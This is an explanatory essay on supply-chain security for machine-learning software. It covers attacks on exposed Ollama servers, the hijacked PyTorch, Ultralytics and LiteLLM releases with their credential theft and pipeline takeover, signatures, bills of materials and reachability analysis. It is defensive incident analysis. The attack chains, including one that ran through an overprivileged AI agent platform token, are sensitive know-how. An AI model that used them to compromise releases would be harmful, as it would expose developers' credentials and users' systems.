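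Most of these requests weren't serious attacks. About 79% were only for information about the server or its models, and some came from companies and researchers who map the internet. More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, such as 7 multiplied by 8, probably to check whether a working model was there. A few persistent visitors also made up much of the total. One sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while a typical visitor sent two or three.

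In 55 requests to download a model, visitors gave a file path as the model name, sometimes for a file containing cloud credentials or private login keys. Other visitors tried to make the server connect to internal addresses, or hid commands for installing a cryptocurrency miner in the settings for a new model. In 27 requests, the sender tried to add a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. One campaign used model names containing CVE numbers, some of which were unrelated to Ollama or didn't exist, so the sender may have been working through an automatically generated list.

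The decoys couldn't run any of these commands, so the study can't show how many attempts would have succeeded against a real server. It does show that strangers will find an exposed Ollama server and that some will try to exploit it.

Updating wouldn't stop all of them. Ollama has no login by default, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can use its models, even if it runs the latest version. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* recommends that operators let such servers accept connections only from their own machine where possible, and otherwise put them behind a login or a private network. The invented company could easily restrict its inference server this way, since only its own program needs to send it requests. It can't do the same for the PDF parser, which has to accept files from strangers for the service to work.

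## Hijacked releases of legitimate packages

The invented company can block outsiders from its inference server, but it still installs whatever the server software's maintainers publish next. The maintainers, anyone who holds a token for uploading to PyPI in their name, and the tools in their build pipeline can all change that release. An attacker who controls any of these can deliver a malicious update.

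Attackers had exploited this kind of trust to attack machine-learning software before 2026. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, the daily test versions of the framework, required a package called torchtriton that the project kept in its own package store. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and for about five days pip installed the attacker's package on Linux machines instead of the real one, although nobody had altered PyTorch itself. In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics. They released the first two by subverting the project's build pipeline and uploaded the other two directly with a stolen token. Attackers used both methods against the gateway LiteLLM in 2026, in the opposite order.

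### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, the security scanner. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used an access token that had leaked three weeks earlier through a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository, according to Akamai (2026). The token let the group publish a malicious version of the scanner. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a movable label, so a pipeline set to use an old, trusted version by its tag could now get the malicious one.

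LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to look for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, give three reasons why this exposed the project. The pipeline didn't require a specific version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to stores of Docker images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run. The scanner could read those credentials, although it didn't need them.

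On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed the pipeline, and the malicious code never entered the main branch of LiteLLM's source code, so a developer who read the code on GitHub would not have found it. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program.

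That addition led to the attack's discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which started the malware again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch traced the crash on his computer to LiteLLM and published a warning. *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* reports that a plug-in he was testing for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. Without the attackers' mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

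The attackers also tried to slow the response. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that they flooded the GitHub discussion of the malware with automated messages and closed it from compromised maintainer accounts.

Soon after compromising LiteLLM, the attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, a communications company's Python library. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which malware steals developers' publishing tokens and attackers use those tokens to put the malware into more packages.

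### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's figure of 46 minutes, which is based on PyPI's public download data. PyPI's own report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would make the interval 2 hours and 59 minutes.

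The two short figures are hard to believe. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts the quarantine at about 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload. But in Integrity360's timeline, McMahon's team didn't discover the malware until 11:48. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, which is 11:58 counting from the first version. If the short figures were right, PyPI would have quarantined the package about half an hour before anyone reported it.

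PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and can check its own records. By that figure, the quarantine began at about 13:11, or 13:24 if counted from the second version. Both times are earlier than Integrity360's 13:38, but the remaining disagreement is much smaller.

The difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed the malware. LiteLLM's update includes scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions, with a preset search window that ends at 12:44 UTC. A company that changed the date but kept those hours could miss a build that installed the malware in the last half hour or so. LiteLLM's written advice is safer because it covers installations up to 16:00.

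The length of the window also changes the odds of installing the hijacked release. Suppose the invented service uses LiteLLM as its gateway client, has no lock file, and rebuilds once a day at a random time. Its chance of building during a 46-minute window is 46/1,440, or 3.2%. For a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes, the chance is 10.6%.

### Downloads and victims

Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted over 119,000 in the whole period. The counts are compatible if Hnyk's covers only the first part of that period.

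PyPI also used its count to estimate how many users accept new releases automatically. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, so PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version without a fixed version number. The estimate assumes that traffic that morning was typical of the week. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed at least one of the malicious versions.

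None of these numbers is a count of victims. A build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day, often to machines that hold few secrets, but a single download can put all of a company's cloud credentials at risk. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) estimates that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. This indicates how many organisations could have been affected, but most of them presumably installed nothing that morning. The official Docker image, for example, was safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

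Whether a download does harm also depends on what makes the malicious code run. According to LiteLLM, Aikido Security discovered a campaign on 11 May 2026 in which attackers had published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the client library of the AI company Mistral. Its malware ran only when a program imported the library, whereas LiteLLM 1.82.8 could steal credentials as soon as anything started Python, even if no program used LiteLLM.

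The May campaign did not affect LiteLLM, because it sends requests to Mistral's models through a general HTTP library and never installs Mistral's package. To learn whether such an attack affects it, a team therefore has to check which packages it installs, since a list of the AI companies whose models it uses would give the wrong answer.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the steps of its pipeline and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

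Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the maintainers' account of how this happened. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code changes and proposed them on GitHub. The team noticed quickly, removed the file from the repository's history and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it 136 days later.

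On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the agent platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes, and LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one that belonged to an owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token and could then control every repository. Two-factor authentication didn't prevent this, because GitHub requires it before issuing this kind of token but not again before sensitive actions.

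Over the next eleven days, the attacker used the pipelines of internal repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to change the repository that controls releases so it would build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of the code. When they couldn't get the change approved, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.

The remaining safeguard normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens of two. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, though doing so might have attracted attention.

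The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. The LiteLLM team noticed shortly before 13:00, and downloads from PyPI stopped by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to them. Users of the official Docker image, who had been safe in March, were therefore exposed longer than PyPI users.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That is about 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The rate may have fallen because more users had pinned their versions, but normal traffic could also have changed. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the account holders' expense. By 26 October,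 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but LiteLLM hasn't identified the October attacker.

### Why the repairs after March didn't prevent October

LiteLLM's repairs matched the causes of the March attack quite closely, and would probably have stopped a repeat of it.

| Weakness in March | Repair | What happened in October |
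|---|---|---|
| The scanner had no fixed version | Fixed versions for build tools | The attacker didn't need a compromised build tool |
| All pipeline steps shared an environment | Separate environments | The attacker changed what the release step built |
| The pipeline stored a long-lived PyPI token | Short-lived tokens | The pipeline obtained a valid token and published the malware |
| Users couldn't verify where a release came from | Signatures | The pipeline signed the malware |

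The third repair is called Trusted Publishing. PyPI stores the identity of a project's build workflow and gives that workflow a short-lived token, so the project has no permanent upload token to steal. PyPI recommends it, and CryptoSlate reported that about 45,000 projects had adopted it by November 2025, which is roughly 7% of the registry. It moves the trust from a token to the workflow, so anyone who can edit the workflow, or choose which code it builds, can publish.

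In both incidents, a tool held a powerful credential that it didn't need. The scanner could read the publishing tokens, and the agent platform held an owner's token when a narrower one would have let it propose changes. After March, LiteLLM concentrated on the credentials that publish a release. The credentials that control the pipeline needed the same attention, including those given to an experiment unrelated to releases.

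The cancelled approval rule is a weaker explanation. Cancelling the rule made the last step easier, but a rule that an owner can switch off protects only against the theft of accounts with fewer permissions than an owner's.

### Where the entry points were visible

A dependency graph of PyPI would have shown that LiteLLM was important, since more than 2,000 packages depended on it, but it would have omitted Trivy, which LiteLLM's users never installed. LiteLLM's maintainers had to look outside the graph for the weak points, and the maintainers in the earlier attacks would have had to do the same.

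| Incident | What the attacker controlled | Where someone could have seen it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | An unclaimed package name on PyPI | Installation instructions that used two package stores |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | The build pipeline, then an upload token | Pipeline configuration |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The scanner, then an upload token | Pipeline configuration |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | An organisation owner's token | A list of the credentials that internal tools held |

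Only the first of these was easy for a user to see. The developers of the invented service could read LiteLLM's requirements, and perhaps its public pipeline configuration, but they couldn't know that an internal agent platform held an owner's token. McMahon's case shows that even a user who knew about all of LiteLLM's weaknesses might not know that a plug-in had installed it.

Maintainers could make a more useful map by working backwards from the release, listing who can publish it, who can change the rules for publishing it, and which tools hold those people's credentials. LiteLLM's agent platform would have appeared among those tools. Such a list helps only if somebody keeps it up to date and acts on it. LiteLLM, for example, already knew in May that the master key needed cancelling.

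### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a short piece of data computed from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the file has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer meant to release it or that the code is harmless.

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff hoped that signing would protect users even if attackers stole publishing credentials. That was reasonable for this kind of attack, because the March attackers uploaded their files directly and could not have signed them with a separate, well-protected key. PyPI makes a similar argument for attestations, which are signed records of the workflow that published a file, since users should be suspicious of a release without the usual record. But a missing signature is a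 useful warning only if the project signs its releases consistently and someone checks them.

The malicious October release had a valid signature because the attacker had taken over the signing process. A user who checked the signature would have trusted this version more than a harmless unsigned one. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later, and in November it switched to keyless signing, which ties each signature to the workflow's identity and leaves no permanent key to steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, since the genuine workflow signed the release.

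Comparing a release with the project's public source code shows whether the release contains code that the repository doesn't. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared twenty earlier PyPI releases this way and found that all of them matched. The same check would have exposed the March versions, whose malicious code was never in the main source code. It might also have exposed the October version, which the pipeline built from another repository. But that version contained compiled malware, and compiled files are difficult to compare with source code unless anyone can rebuild them and get an identical result. An attacker with an owner's token could also have put the malicious code into the public repository. The release would then have matched the source, and only someone reading the code carefully would have noticed the attack.

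### Releases that weaken a model

All the LiteLLM malware stole credentials, which eventually leaves signs such as unexpected network traffic or cloud bills. A hijacked release could instead make a model worse. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes attacks in which harmless-looking code makes a model less robust, so an attacker can more easily cause it to make mistakes. Python makes this easier than many languages because one installed package can replace another package's functions while a program runs.

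In the invented service, a hijacked numerical library could slightly change the inference server's calculations. The service would answer ordinary questions normally, no secrets would leave the machine, and a scanner for password-stealing code would find nothing. Testing the model before deployment might not help, since the change is in the software around the model and could arrive with a later update. The developers would have to repeat their tests after each update and include hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones.

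Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz also used a language model to analyse developers' discussions in 50 leading machine-learning projects on GitHub, and found about the same awareness of supply-chain security as in other software. Discussions are an imperfect guide, because a project may protect its releases well without talking about it, or talk about security and still forget to revoke a key. The attack they describe is a research demonstration, whereas attackers have already repeatedly used hijacked releases to steal credentials. Stolen credentials are easy to use or sell, while a weakened model is valuable only to someone with a reason to attack that particular system.

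## Listing the components: inventories and bills of materials

After each hijacked release of 2026, people who ran Python software needed to know whether they had installed it, and on which machines. The developers of the invented document service wouldn't learn much from its requirements file, because it names only three packages, and a hijacked tokeniser would not be one of them. They need an inventory, a list of the components they actually use. The several ways to make one produce different lists.

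### Ways of finding components

Reading the requirements file takes almost no effort, but it finds only the three packages that the developers asked for. To find the others, a program can resolve versions as pip does and follow the links until nothing new appears:

```
to_check = the project's own requirements
chosen   = empty table of packages and versions
links    = empty list

while to_check is not empty:
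    take one requirement (parent, package, range) from to_check
    add "parent -> package" to links

    if package is already in chosen:
        if its chosen version is outside range:
            backtrack (undo earlier choices, try older versions)
        go on to the next requirement

    version = newest release of package that fits range
              and works on this machine
    if there is none:
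        backtrack
    chosen[package] = version
    add that version's requirements to to_check,
        except any that don't apply to this machine

return chosen, links
```

For the invented service, the loop handles ten requirements, three from the requirements file and seven between packages. Seven of the ten lead to a new package. The other three are for packages the program has already chosen (the gateway client, the HTTP client and the tokeniser), so it only records the link. Checking for packages it has already chosen also keeps the program from running forever when two packages require each other.

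A lock file stores the result of this work, so a tool that reads one gets the same seven packages without contacting PyPI. But Python's package managers use different lock file formats, and some don't write a lock file. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico, 2024) found that inventory tools ignore formats they don't support.

Resolution and lock files describe what an installer should install. The command `pip freeze` lists the Python packages actually in an environment, including any that someone added by hand or that the program no longer needs.

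None of these methods finds the native library inside the numerical library. To find it, a tool has to examine the compiled files. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), such tools look for embedded version data, recognisable text and other traces. They can therefore miss a library that has left no clear trace.

Another approach is to record what the program loads while it runs. This can reveal an optional package that the program picks up at startup, or code that arrives with a model. But if no customer uploads a PDF during the recording, the PDF parser may not appear in it.

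Finding the ninth component, the security scanner, requires looking in the pipeline's configuration. GitHub's inventory tool does some of this automatically. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) collected the tool's lists for 1,000 popular Python repositories and found 7,423 pipeline add-ons, or about seven per repository. The tool lists add-ons named in a configuration file, but it can't detect a program that a script downloads during the build.

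| Method | Components found in the service | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the requirements file | 3 | Almost none |
| Resolving versions and following links | 7 | Access to PyPI; may have to run a package's build script |
| Reading a lock file | 7 | Keeping the file up to date |
| Inspecting the installed environment | 7 | Access to every environment |
| Also examining compiled files | 8 | Slow scans and uncertain matches |
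| Watching the program run | Up to 8 | A slower program and the need for realistic use |
| Also listing pipeline tools | 9 | Mostly manual work |

Even nine is too low under the wide definition of a dependency, because none of these methods would reliably find the message code that the inference server's developers copied from another project.

### Why the same requirements give different lists

Suppose the developers resolve their requirements on Monday, and on Tuesday the tokeniser's maintainer publishes a version that needs an extra package. If the version range allows the new release, a fresh installation on Wednesday will contain eight packages. Monday's list would have the wrong version of the tokeniser and omit the new package.

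The operating system matters because a package may require another package only under certain conditions. Click, which is installed with the web framework Flask, requires a package called colorama only on Windows, so installing Flask adds one more package on Windows than on Linux. Conditions can also depend on the version of Python.

Graphics hardware can make a bigger difference to an inventory in machine learning. PyTorch's developers publish separate builds for ordinary processors and for NVIDIA graphics cards, and the NVIDIA builds for Linux require extra packages containing NVIDIA's own libraries. An inventory made on a laptop will omit a lot of the native code on an inference server with NVIDIA cards.

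The installer uv records these conditions in its lock file, according to bernat.tech, so one file can serve several platforms. That file may list packages that a particular machine never installs, so an accurate inventory of the service has to come from the environment that runs it or an identical copy.

### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, puts an inventory into a form that other programs can read. For each component it normally gives a name, a version and an identifier, and it records which components depend on which. Part of one for the invented service might look like this:

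```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "tokeniser",
      "type": "library",
      "name": "tokeniser",
      "version": "2.1.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/tokeniser@2.1.0"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "gateway-client", "dependsOn": ["http-client", "tokeniser"]}
  ]
}
```

The `purl` line gives the package URL, which combines the registry, name and version. A scanner can look it up in a database of known flaws without confusing a Python package with an npm package of the same name. Many bills of materials also include licences and file hashes.

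The example uses CycloneDX, a format from the security organisation OWASP. The main alternative, the Linux Foundation's SPDX, began as a way to track licences. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) searched GitHub for projects that run bill-of-materials tools in their pipelines and found 1,087 that used only CycloneDX tools, 307 that used only SPDX tools, and 1,032 whose tools handled both formats.

Both formats now have extensions for machine learning. CycloneDX can list a model as a component and attach a model card, which describes what the model does, how its developers trained it and where it works badly. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI systems and for datasets. Few projects use these extensions so far, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026).

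PEP 770, a Python standard, reserves a folder in a package's metadata where whoever builds the package can put a bill of materials for bundled code. A tool like auditwheel can write this file automatically as it copies libraries into a wheel. A scanner could then read the name of the invented service's native library instead of inferring it from compiled code. This helps only with wheels that contain such a file, which older wheels don't.

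### How accurate the lists are for Python projects

Cofano and colleagues built twelve small Python projects that required the same six packages but used different packaging tools. They ran four inventory tools on each project and compared the 48 resulting lists. Syft and Trivy, which only read files, left out packages without a stated version. Syft also turned version ranges into exact versions, listing `flask>=2.0` as version 2.0 even though pip would install the newest release. A scanner would then report flaws that the installed version no longer has and miss any introduced later. Most of the tools ignored `pyproject.toml`, the recommended place for a project's requirements, so a project that listed its packages only there could get an empty list with no warning.

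Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, tested how mistakes in bills of materials affect a search for known flaws. They used five tools to list the components of 1,000 PyPI packages, then ran a flaw scanner on the lists. For comparison, they installed each package and scanned what was there. The best tool, cdxgen, had an average precision of 17% (the share of reported flaws that are real) and an average recall of 21% (the share of real flaws that the scan reports).

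Precision was low because the tools had read files that pip doesn't use, so on average about 75% of the packages in the lists were never installed. The recall figure is harder to believe. Cdxgen's lists led to 978 false alarms but only five missed flaws in the whole test, which seems too few for a tool that misses four-fifths of what it should find. The study is therefore better evidence that bad lists waste people's time than that they hide flaws.

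The researchers also wrote an extension that lists components with pip's own resolver, and false alarms fell to 47. The comparison favored the extension because pip had also produced the installations it was checked against, but someone who installs software with pip would get the same benefit.

Two studies from 2026 measured whether the lists contain the right packages, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, two researchers checked 100 small Python repositories by hand, using requirements files and import statements. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed the requirements of 200 Python repositories and recorded the result with `pip freeze`. In the table, precision is the share of listed packages that are correct, and recall is the share of correct packages that the tool lists.

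| Tool | How researchers found the correct packages | Precision | Recall | Correct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | By hand | 74% | 59% | 64% |
| GitHub | Installation | 34% | 57% | 22% |
| Microsoft | By hand | 15% | 24% | 11% |
| Microsoft | Installation | 44% | 66% | 70% |
| Syft | By hand | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Syft | Installation | 13% | 34% | 31% |

GitHub's tool looks much better than Microsoft's in the first study and worse in the second. Much of the contradiction probably comes from what each study counted as correct. About three-quarters of the packages in the 100 repositories that the researchers checked by hand had no stated version. For those packages, Wang and colleagues marked a tool as right only if it left the version blank. Bhuiyan and colleagues marked a tool as right only if it gave the version that pip had installed. A tool that works out versions for itself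 will therefore tend to do badly under Wang and colleagues' rule and well under Bhuiyan and colleagues'. The studies also used different versions of the tools, and GitHub's tool produced usable lists for only 36 of the 100 hand-checked repositories.

The second test is more relevant to a hijacked release, since the team needs to know what is on its machines. Even the best results on that test are poor. If Microsoft's tool performed at its average level on the invented service, it would find about five of the seven packages and add five or six that pip hadn't installed. Some of those extras might be real non-Python components, because `pip freeze` lists only Python packages and many repositories also contain JavaScript or other code.

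GitHub's tool did far better on JavaScript projects, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 87%. This result is a little circular, because the researchers chose only JavaScript projects with lock files and treated those files, which the tool could read directly, as the correct answer. Still, it suggests that a Python team could get a much better list by keeping a lock file that its inventory tool can read. At the moment, many projects don't record the versions of all their packages. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 Python packages that GitHub had listed without a version, and in 62% of cases the project's requirements file didn't state one either.

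The lists also depend heavily on which tool made them and which version of it was used. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 repositories in October 2024 and ran newer versions of the same tools a year later. On Python projects, the lists from two different tools shared about 10% of packages on average in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The lists from the old and new versions of a single tool shared only 47%. A company that upgrades its inventory tool may therefore see packages appear on its list or disappear from it although its software hasn't changed.

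### Lists of models and datasets

Tests of tools that list AI components have mostly measured whether the lists are complete, which is easier to check than whether they are correct. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores each list out of 100 by how many fields it has filled in. The average was 54.3, and no list scored above 68.7.

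| Information | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Known limitations | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text. A score that counts filled fields will therefore overstate how much a reader can learn from a list.

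The researchers attribute many of the gaps to model publishers who write too little. That is surely part of the problem, but the 0% for intended use looks more like a fault in the generator, since it would be strange if no publisher of nearly 98,000 models had written down what a model was for. The fields in the study also don't show whether a model comes with code that runs when a program loads it, the security detail the invented company would most want to know.

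Two smaller tests had more encouraging results. The generator described in *AIGen* (2026) uses a language model to write the entries. It filled in 124 fields across eight open-source projects, and the generator's developers rated 91% of them perfect or good. They had added software to each project's training code to record what happened, which a company can't do for a model it downloads. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), staff at a large software company could automatically fill in 40% of the fields for other organisations' models. None of these three tests compared the lists with a known set of models, datasets and loading code, so nobody can yet give an error rate like those for Python packages.

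### What official guidance asks for

The current US guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 29 July 2026 with partner agencies from thirteen other countries. It replaces a list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI systems. New fields include each component's licence and hash, the name and version of the tool that made the SBOM, and the stage at which it was made, such as before or after the build. SBOM authors should also state explicitly when they don't know something. CISA says the document creates no new requirements.

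In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a separate document listing the extra information that an AI system may need. These elements, which aren't mandatory either, fall under seven headings: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. If the invented service used a downloaded model, the model's entry would include its producer, version and file hash, any earlier model it was based on and the software it needs. The order-lookup tool server would belong in the description of how data moves through the system, which covers outside services and the protocols that agents use.

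The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. The Act applies in full from December 2027. The bill must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a list of the three packages in the requirements file might be enough. A purely online service like the invented one may fall outside the Act, since it covers products.

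A 2021 executive order made bills of materials part of federal software purchasing in the United States. A January 2026 memorandum from the White House budget office now lets each agency decide whether to ask for them, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

The criticism in TechInformed's title seems fair. A list can have every field filled in and still omit the package that matters, and accuracy studies suggest that this is common. Automatic tools don't always fill in every field either. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected 10,000 lists from GitHub, covering ten programming languages, and none met even the 2021 minimum because they didn't name the components' suppliers.

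### Whether the lists help in an incident

The main argument for keeping bills of materials is that they save time in an emergency. According to bernat.tech, a company with good lists can find out whether a compromised release affects it in minutes instead of days. This is one experienced maintainer's estimate, not a measurement, but it is plausible for a company with hundreds of applications, because someone can search one collection of lists instead of asking every team to check its own machines.

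Searching the lists works only if the company made them at the right time. Suppose the invented service used LiteLLM as its gateway client with no lock file, and its pipeline ran at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026. Pip would have installed the malicious version 1.82.8. If the pipeline had saved a list of installed packages during that build, a search for the version number would have found it immediately. A list generated from the requirements file the next day would have shown the newest clean version instead, and the company would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The company therefore needs to keep a list for every build, including builds it has since replaced. Even those lists would have missed Callum McMahon's copy of LiteLLM, which came through a code editor's plug-in on his own computer.

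Critics also say that few people use these lists. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found files that served a purpose such as managing flaws or licences in only 0.56% of repositories. Some of the 620 files listed component versions with severe known flaws that had not been fixed.

The 0.56% probably understates how many projects make such lists. *The State of SBOM Tools* explains that developers usually generate them for official releases and don't store them with the source code. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey with a much higher figure, in which 90% of 341 organisations were using bills of materials or planning to, but this includes organisations that hadn't started. Teams may have read the lists and left the flaws unfixed because they decided that their programs never run the flawed code. But a pipeline can also produce a new list every day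 for years without anyone opening one. To avoid this, the invented company could have a program compare its saved lists with each new report of a malicious release and alert a named person when it finds a match.

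## Whether flawed code can be reached

A scanner that compares the invented company's component lists with a database of known flaws will usually report more flaws than an attacker could use. The service may never run the flawed function, or may run it only on data that no outsider controls. Reachability analysis is meant to identify the flawed code that an application can execute. It can save a lot of work, but wrongly marking a flaw unreachable is dangerous because developers tend to stop looking at flaws marked that way.

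### Three questions about a flaw

People use "reachable" loosely to mean that the application can call the flawed function, that an attacker's input can get to it, or that the other conditions for harm hold, such as a particular setting. Four made-up flaws in the document service show how a flaw can be reachable in one sense but not another.

| Flaw | Can the service call it? | Can an attacker's input get there? | Do the conditions hold? |
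|---|---|---|---|
| PDF parser mishandles malformed tables | Yes | Yes, in an uploaded file | Yes |
| HTTP client mishandles replies when using a proxy | Yes | Yes, from a hostile website | No, the service uses no proxy |
| Tokeniser crashes on a malformed vocabulary file | Yes | No, the developers supply that file | Not relevant |
| Numerical library misreads an old file format | No, nothing calls that function | Not relevant | Not relevant |

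Only the PDF parser needs an urgent fix. The others could come to need one, for example if the company installed a proxy or let customers supply their own models.

Most reachability tools check only whether a chain of calls leads to the flawed code. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) counts an application as affected only if an attacker controls a path to that code and the program can get into a state that triggers the flaw. One of its examples is the database MongoDB 8.2.6, which includes a flawed version of the compression library Brotli. A call graph would connect the two, but MongoDB's default settings use other compression methods for network messages. An administrator who switched Brotli on would have to check again whether MongoDB is affected.

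### Building a call graph

A call graph is a map of a program's functions, with an arrow from each function to the ones it calls. It is much more detailed than a dependency graph, where each point is a whole package.

Static analysis builds the graph by reading the code without running it. The tool first parses each file and lists the functions it defines. For each call, it then works out which definition the name refers to, following imports into other files and packages. Method calls such as `reader.parse()` are harder because many classes may have a `parse` method, so the tool has to infer the type of `reader`. *NoCFG* (2021) points out that matching method names alone is imprecise, and that Python's lack of type declarations makes the usual alternatives less effective.

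Once the graph exists, a simple search finds everything the application can call:

```
reached  = the application's entry points
to_visit = copy of reached

while to_visit is not empty:
    take one function f from to_visit
    for each function g that f calls:
        if g is not in reached:
            add g to reached and to to_visit

a flaw is callable if its function is in reached
```

The result depends on the choice of entry points. For the document service, these would be the functions that handle web requests. *CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026), a system for ranking security alerts, leaves out test files because tests import so much that nearly everything would seem reachable.

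Native libraries need their own call graph because a tool that analyzes Python can't follow calls into compiled code. Alexopoulos and colleagues build separate graphs for the Python and compiled parts and join them where one calls the other. This let them trace a path from the package scppin through igraph to a flawed function in igraph's copy of libxml2.

### Why Python code is hard to analyse

Suppose the retrieval framework chooses a parser like this:

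```python
READERS = {"pdf": parse_pdf, "txt": parse_text}

def handle_upload(file):
    reader = READERS[file.extension]
    return reader(file)
```

The uploaded file determines which function `reader` refers to. A tool that can't follow values through the dictionary won't draw an arrow to `parse_pdf`, so the search will mark the PDF parser as unreachable even though any customer can reach it.

*When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports a test in which Joern, a code-analysis tool, missed a call made through a dictionary. Joern also missed functions that Python runs without a visible call, for instance when a program reads certain attributes of an object.

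Machine-learning software is harder to analyse for several reasons. A framework may load plug-ins that the application's code never names. Some models come with Python files that may be absent when the analysis runs. A model file can also determine which functions run, as in the Keras attacks that Digregorio and colleagues found. Compiled code in numerical packages makes the analysis harder too.

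To measure the effect of missing calls, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran two small command-line programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern's graph showed 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but at least 113 of them ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86. A separate tool had flagged possible security problems in five of the supposedly unreachable functions, and all five ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains of websites, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

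These error rates are too high to apply to Python in general, because the researchers chose programs for which Joern disagreed with a hand-built call graph. They also examined the programs' own functions instead of those in dependencies. But paths to dependencies begin in the application's own code, so an error there can hide every flaw further along the path. In asciinema, adding four missing calls to the graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

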